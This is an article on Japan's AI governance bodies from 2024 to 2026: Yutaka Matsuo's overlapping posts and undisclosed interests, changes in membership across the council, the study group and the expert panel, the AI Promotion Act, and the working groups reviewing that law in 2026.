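Matsuo has held many other positions while advising the government. The table lists the main ones, with dates from his university profile except where noted below.

| Organisation | Role | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Deep Learning Association | Chair | 2017 |
| SoftBank Group | Outside director | 2019 |
| Matsuo Institute | Technical adviser | 2020 |
| Council for Achieving New Capitalism | Expert member | 2021 |
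| AI Robot Association | Director | 2024 |
| Tokyo AI Strategy Council (metropolitan government) | Chair | 2024 |
| Panasonic Holdings | Outside director | 2025 |
| Council for Japan's Growth Strategy | Expert member | 2025 |
| Cabinet Secretariat panel on national security | Member | 2026 |

The profile appears to date the New Capitalism post to 2023, but Matsuo's own slides from May 2024 and April 2025 give 2021. The profile lists all nine positions as current and includes appointments from 2026, so he probably still holds most of them. But it still lists him as chair of the study group, which completed its interim report in February 2025, so some of its entries may be out of date.

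Some of these organisations had an interest in what the council discussed. SoftBank planned to invest up to 10 trillion yen in AI, including chips and data centres, according to Matsuo's slides for the foreign press. Two leaders of the Deep Learning Association, Matsuo and managing director Ryutaro Okada, sat on the 14-member study group. (Atsushi Okada, the lawyer on the council, is a different person.) In his paper to the council, Matsuo counted his laboratory's start-ups among Japan's achievements. He also proposed an intermediary that would win defence contracts and pass the work on to start-ups.

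None of this is evidence of misconduct. Matsuo's proposals would have helped start-ups in general, and experts in a fast-moving industry often have ties to it. He also did not hide his own ties. The slides that described SoftBank's plans began with a biography that included his directorship.

The official record was less open, with rosters identifying Matsuo only as a professor at the University of Tokyo. The study group's founding document did not require members to declare interests or step aside, and the minutes of the three joint meetings do not mention anyone doing so. No separate disclosure rule for the council has been found, nor has any published criticism or defence of Matsuo's combination of posts. A short public list of each member's interests would have let readers judge for themselves.

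### The United Nations panel

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended Matsuo as one of 40 members of the new Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which had attracted more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly had yet to approve the list when Jiji Press published *University of Tokyo Prof. Matsuo Chosen for U.N. Panel on AI* (2026). Matsuo's university profile now lists him as a panel member from 2026.

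Guterres described the panel as fully independent. Its job is to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and its members include specialists in human rights and child development as well as machine learning. It was due to complete its first annual report before a conference in Geneva in July 2026.

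## How the membership changed from 2024 to 2026

The council's membership did not change. The Cabinet Office's rosters for the first, second, eighth and tenth meetings list the same eight people, and only their job titles differ. For example, Kitano's title at Sony Research had changed from chief executive to president by the tenth meeting, in July 2024. New people came in through two new bodies, the AI Institutional Study Group of 2024 and the AI Strategy Expert Panel of 2025.

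### The study group

Matsuo's deputy in the 14-member study group was Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute, a public body that develops ways of testing AI systems. Because the group had to consider legislation, it included several members with legal expertise. Naoto Ikugai taught in Hitotsubashi University's law school, Susumu Hirano was a dean at Chuo University, and Keiji Tonomura and Shinnosuke Fukuoka were practising lawyers. Several members came from industry bodies or large companies. Unlike the council, the group also had a consumer expert, Yuka Kakinuma of a national association of consumer advisers, and a cybersecurity expert, Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecommunications company NTT. Fumiko Kudo, one of the six guests Kishida had met two days before the council's first meeting, joined as an academic at Osaka University. The Cabinet Office's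 roster from December 2024 has the same 14 names as the original list.

The group's main contribution to the AI Promotion Act was the plan for a light law that would leave most risks to existing legislation. It held seven meetings and 15 hearings with researchers, companies and others, according to the official summary of its interim report (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会). Council members joined some of these meetings. Ema, Okada and Sadoshima attended the one on 10 September 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). Two AI companies there asked the government to rely on soft law and existing statutes, and some members replied that hard law was sometimes necessary. The interim report took a middle course. It would limit regulation to matters on which companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, but it called for a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for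 information, Jiji Press reported. It also recommended stronger central leadership, a national AI strategy and official guidelines. All of these have counterparts in the Act. *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (2025), by Minoru Kiuchi, then the science and technology minister, shows this by summarising the report and the Act on successive slides. Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. It created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, required an AI Basic Plan, and obliged companies to cooperate with government measures, but it gave the government power only to investigate and advise.

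### From the council to the expert panel

The council held its fourteenth and last known meeting on 2 June 2025, five days after the Act passed. It lasted half an hour. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists five of the eight members as present: Matsuo, Okada, Kawahara, Sadoshima and Yamaguchi. They discussed the Act and the AI chapter of the government's annual innovation strategy.

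No order dissolving the council has been found, but it seems to have stopped meeting once the AI Strategy Expert Panel took over its work. At the panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025, Kiuchi noted that many of those present had also served on the council or the study group, and thanked them for their part in the Act. The members then elected Matsuo as chair, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

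The panel began with 16 members. All eight council members stayed, five people joined them from the study group, and three were new. The table compares the three rosters, giving panel members' posts as of 2025 and everyone else's as of December 2024.

| Member | Main post | Council | Study group | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo | Professor, University of Tokyo | Chair | Chair | Chair |
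| Arisa Ema | Associate professor, University of Tokyo | Yes | – | Yes |
| Atsushi Okada | Lawyer, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto | Yes | – | Yes |
| Yoshihiro Kawahara | Professor, University of Tokyo | Yes | – | Yes |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology fellow, Sony Group | Yes | – | Yes |
| Yohei Sadoshima | President, Cork | Yes | – | Yes |
| Kunihiro Tanaka | President, Sakura Internet | Yes | – | Yes |
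| Shinichi Yamaguchi | Associate professor, International University of Japan | Yes | – | Yes |
| Akiko Murakami | Head, AI Safety Institute | – | Deputy chair | Yes |
| Naoto Ikugai | Professor of law, Hitotsubashi University | – | Yes | Yes |
| Miho Naganuma | Senior professional, NEC | – | Yes | Yes |
| Yuko Harayama | Head, GPAI Tokyo centre | – | Yes | Yes |
| Shinnosuke Fukuoka | Lawyer, Nishimura & Asahi | – | Yes | Yes |
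| Ren Ito | Co-founder, Sakana AI | – | – | Yes |
| Yosuke Okada | Chief executive, ABEJA | – | – | Yes |
| Masaya Mori | Chief AI officer, Hakuhodo DY Holdings | – | – | Yes |
| Ryutaro Okada | Managing director, Japan Deep Learning Association | – | Yes | – |
| Koichiro Okamoto | Vice-chair, Software Association | – | Yes | – |
| Yuka Kakinuma | Deputy head of a consumer education institute | – | Yes | – |
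| Fumiko Kudo | Associate professor, Osaka University | – | Yes | – |
| Keiji Tonomura | Lawyer, Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu | – | Yes | – |
| Yuri Nakao | Research manager, Fujitsu | – | Yes | – |
| Susumu Hirano | Professor and dean, Chuo University | – | Yes | – |
| Mihoko Matsubara | Chief cybersecurity strategist, NTT | – | Yes | – |

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an international body whose Tokyo centre supports expert projects. Sakana AI and ABEJA are Japanese AI companies, and Hakuhodo DY is an advertising group.

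The three newcomers all worked for companies, and each spoke at the first meeting about how Japan could catch up. Ito thought that the period when larger models were always better was ending, and that Japan should keep several models available and combine them for different uses, partly to avoid depending on any one. This differed in emphasis from the early call within the council for a Japanese model on the scale of GPT-3. Yosuke Okada saw an opportunity in "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, because Japanese industry could supply data from real workplaces. Mori made a similar point about manufacturers' engineering records and the unwritten knowledge of skilled workers, and also asked for continuing research into which jobs AI would replace and which it would support.

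The panel also worked more openly than the council. Its minutes name the member who gave each opinion, so readers don't have to guess from the order of speaking. Its first meeting lasted 100 minutes and later ones two hours, but with 16 members that still left only six or seven minutes each.

### Who was not carried over

Eight of the study group's 14 members did not join the panel. Kakinuma was one of them, which left the panel without a consumer representative. No published explanation for the choice has been found.

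Judging by the study group's records, Kakinuma had probably used the seat to raise consumer concerns. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the joint meeting on 26 December 2024, one member spoke almost entirely about consumers, describing investment scams that used deepfakes, AI-driven phishing, and advertising that steered people's purchases without their noticing. The speaker wanted strict legislation against fraud, while other members mostly praised the draft report for its restraint. On 4 February 2025 a speaker again asked for stronger consumer rights. Neither speaker is named in the minutes, but Kakinuma is the most likely candidate for both.

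Other members partly filled the gap. At the panel's first meeting, Harayama argued that protecting vulnerable people was a central task of government, and that the government should act before AI did irreversible harm to children and teenagers. Ema asked for the Basic Plan to include the dignity of each individual, and warned that biased systems could make life harder for people who were already disadvantaged. Ema also wanted the word "trustworthy" added to the government's slogan about making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

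The Cabinet Office's November 2025 outline of the plan left the slogan unchanged, though it used the phrase "trustworthy AI" elsewhere. Its list of risks included discrimination and excessive dependence on AI. Ema had been raising the issue of dependence since 2023, but Harayama had raised it too, and officials wrote the outline, so the credit is not Ema's alone.

The panel also lost its only cybersecurity specialist when Matsubara was not carried over. The loss mattered more in 2026. That April, Tanaka told the panel that AI could find and attack unknown flaws within tens of minutes of a company publishing new firmware (the software built into devices), and that human defenders were struggling to keep up. By autumn, cyberattacks were one of the main reasons for reconsidering the AI Promotion Act.

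### Employers and opinions

The panel had seven company members, five academics, two lawyers and two heads of public or international bodies, classified by their main posts. Companies held 44 per cent of the seats, up from 38 per cent on the council. This increase is weak evidence that the panel had become slightly more favourable to business, because members' main posts are not a reliable guide to what they think.

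Many members have more than one post. Murakami counts here as the head of a public body, but Kiuchi's slides also list Murakami as chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan. Counting Murakami as a company member would raise the number of company members to eight, half the panel. Naganuma works for NEC but sat on the study group as a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Matsuo counts as an academic despite his company directorships.

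People from the same company can also disagree, or change their minds. ABEJA's lawyer, Naohiro Furukawa, told the study group in September 2024 that rules for particular uses of AI were enough and that regulating large generative models would obstruct innovation. A year later ABEJA's chief executive, Yosuke Okada, told the panel that laws and guidelines might not keep up, so companies should build their own governance systems. At the 9 April 2026 meeting Okada went further, suggesting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, that Japan consider making safety mechanisms mandatory, with AI rather than people doing the checking.

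Naganuma, also from a technology company, sent written comments to the same meeting with a different emphasis. Naganuma wrote that companies were already improving their own practices, and that new arrangements for sharing information about AI risks should not duplicate existing ones or burden businesses too much. Naganuma also called for caution in setting numerical targets for investment.

The legal experts did not agree entirely either. Ikugai thought the AI Promotion Act needed continual improvement and pointed out that its system for collecting information was voluntary. Atsushi Okada was more interested in making full use of the existing Act, for example by quickly using its investigative powers against serious copyright violations. At the first meeting, Fukuoka had proposed more ambitious measures, including a compensation fund for harm caused by AI and a discussion of independent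 certification.

Sadoshima's views also changed, though any of them could be consistent with a publisher's interests. Sadoshima was very probably the speaker who warned against overprotecting creators in November 2023. In September 2025, however, Sadoshima called it essential to disclose the data AI was trained on and to pay rights holders, perhaps through a central body like the one that collects music royalties in Japan. By April 2026 Sadoshima was also worried about artists who worked only with AI, because they faced more criticism in Japan than abroad.

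### The working groups of 2026

The Cabinet Office's minutes show that Matsuo still chaired the panel at its sixth meeting, on 26 June 2026, and that 12 of the 16 members attended. As of 9 November, officials had not published minutes of the seventh meeting, held on 26 October. The June minutes are therefore the latest confirmation that he is chair, though there is no sign that he has stepped down.

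The papers for the October meeting described three working groups. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), gives the size of each group and names one member but not the chairs.

Seven people, including Joji Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, were to consider legal reform. Shishido was not on the panel's 2025 roster but had advised the study group as an outside expert. In slides dated 23 August 2024, Shishido recommended combining hard and soft law. Shishido doubted that a general AI law could avoid regulating too much or too little while experience of AI was so limited, but rejected the idea that hard law necessarily damages innovation, arguing that vague guidance can damage it too.

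The group considered a narrower and more serious subject than the study group had, namely the danger to life from people misusing highly capable AI or from such AI behaving unexpectedly. Its first meeting was due on 28 October. At its second, on 11 November, it discussed a draft that would require companies to ensure the safety of AI above a certain level of capability. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the draft would also let the government demand reports and issue orders backed by penalties.

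A week later the group had an outline of its conclusions. 日本時事新聞 reported that it covered AI that people could use for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. Foreign companies would have the same duties as Japanese ones, and penalties would apply only to those that failed to report or disobeyed an order. The study group had proposed much less in its interim report. The original eight members and officials had already discussed binding rules for the developers of the riskiest AI in May 2024.

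Matsuo was one of six people in the second working group, which was to choose indicators of progress on the AI Basic Plan. The government had adopted the first plan in December 2025 and a second in July 2026. The group was due to start in November and to settle the indicators by the end of the financial year in March 2027. One question was how to measure whether AI had changed the way organisations work, rather than just how many had adopted it. Another was whether to include public and private investment, the kind of target Naganuma had urged caution about.

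Matsuo's own laboratory already produces data of this kind. The October papers included the economy ministry's comparison of AI use by occupation, based on material from the laboratory's Japan AI Index. The index used anonymised records from Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. According to a note in the papers, these figures did not directly measure general AI use or its effect on productivity. Matsuo's group would therefore have to judge how useful the statistics were, though his laboratory had helped to create them.

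The third group had five members, including Mori, and was to examine AI's effects on work, education, and mental and physical health. It continued earlier work. Mori had told the panel in April that a working group had broken the vague idea of "human capability" into parts. According to the papers, the third group first met on 6 October, three weeks before the panel discussed it.

The October papers also pointed to a gap in the panel's membership. A survey of 96,156 workers in July 2025 found that 46.8 per cent of those in information and communications worked for organisations that had introduced or were trying out generative AI, compared with 17.7 per cent in construction, 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport, and 8.9 per cent in health and social care. None of the 16 people on the 2025 roster had a main post in any of the last three industries, although the government wanted a short-term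 plan for spreading AI in those fields by the end of 2026. The study group had, however, heard from an executive of the delivery company Yamato Transport.

### The AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council

On 20 October 2026 the cabinet also approved the creation of a separate body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, to promote the use of AI across government and society. It replaced a digital reform council dating from 2023. Eight ministers fill its 13 ministerial seats because some hold several posts, according to 日本時事新聞. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, and the minister for AI and digital reform, Toshiharu Furukawa, co-chair it.

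Ten outside experts sit with the ministers. Nine of them spoke at the first meeting, on 22 October, and 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026) lists them with their posts:

- Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories
- Takahiro Sato, mayor of Yamagata
- Joji Shishido, professor at the University of Tokyo
- Makiko Nakamuro, professor at Keio University
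- Yutaka Matsuo, professor at the University of Tokyo
- Emiko Maruyama, professor at Keio University
- Tsugumasa Muraoka, governor of Yamaguchi prefecture
- Akio Yamaguchi, chair of IBM Japan and head of a business leaders' association
- Kyoko Yoshinaga, project associate professor at Keio University

The tenth member, whose surname is Kubota, was absent. Only Matsuo and Kitano had belonged to the original AI Strategy Council. The membership included a mayor and a governor for the first time, and both asked at the meeting for help with the practical side of adopting AI. Sato said that licences, cloud services and security were very expensive for local governments, and asked for national funding and a cheap shared system. Muraoka asked for safety standards covering AI from development to use.

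Maruyama, a specialist in civil and consumer law, asked who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf. Maruyama said that requiring a person to confirm each purchase would fit existing law but be too slow for some transactions. Shishido wanted the government to collect information from AI developers, including reports required by law, and to publish its assessments quickly. In a paper for the meeting, Shishido linked this proposal to the possibility that AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves could destabilise society, according to 日本時事新聞.

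The meeting lasted thirty minutes. Kihara ended it by asking ministers to prepare an interim summary by the end of the year, describing how AI should have changed government, industry and daily life by 2030. He also asked Furukawa to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws, the Prime Minister's Office reported. The legal review went to the working group under Matsuo's panel, and the panel had already spent its October meeting on the picture of 2030, so it was contributing to an agenda that ministers had set.

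The new council also has an expert panel, which is easily confused with Matsuo's. It first met on 24 November 2026 to discuss responsibility for AI agents' contracts and how far AI may do work legally reserved for licensed professionals. 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel would next meet on 3 December and aimed to settle the basic approach to regulation before the end of the year.
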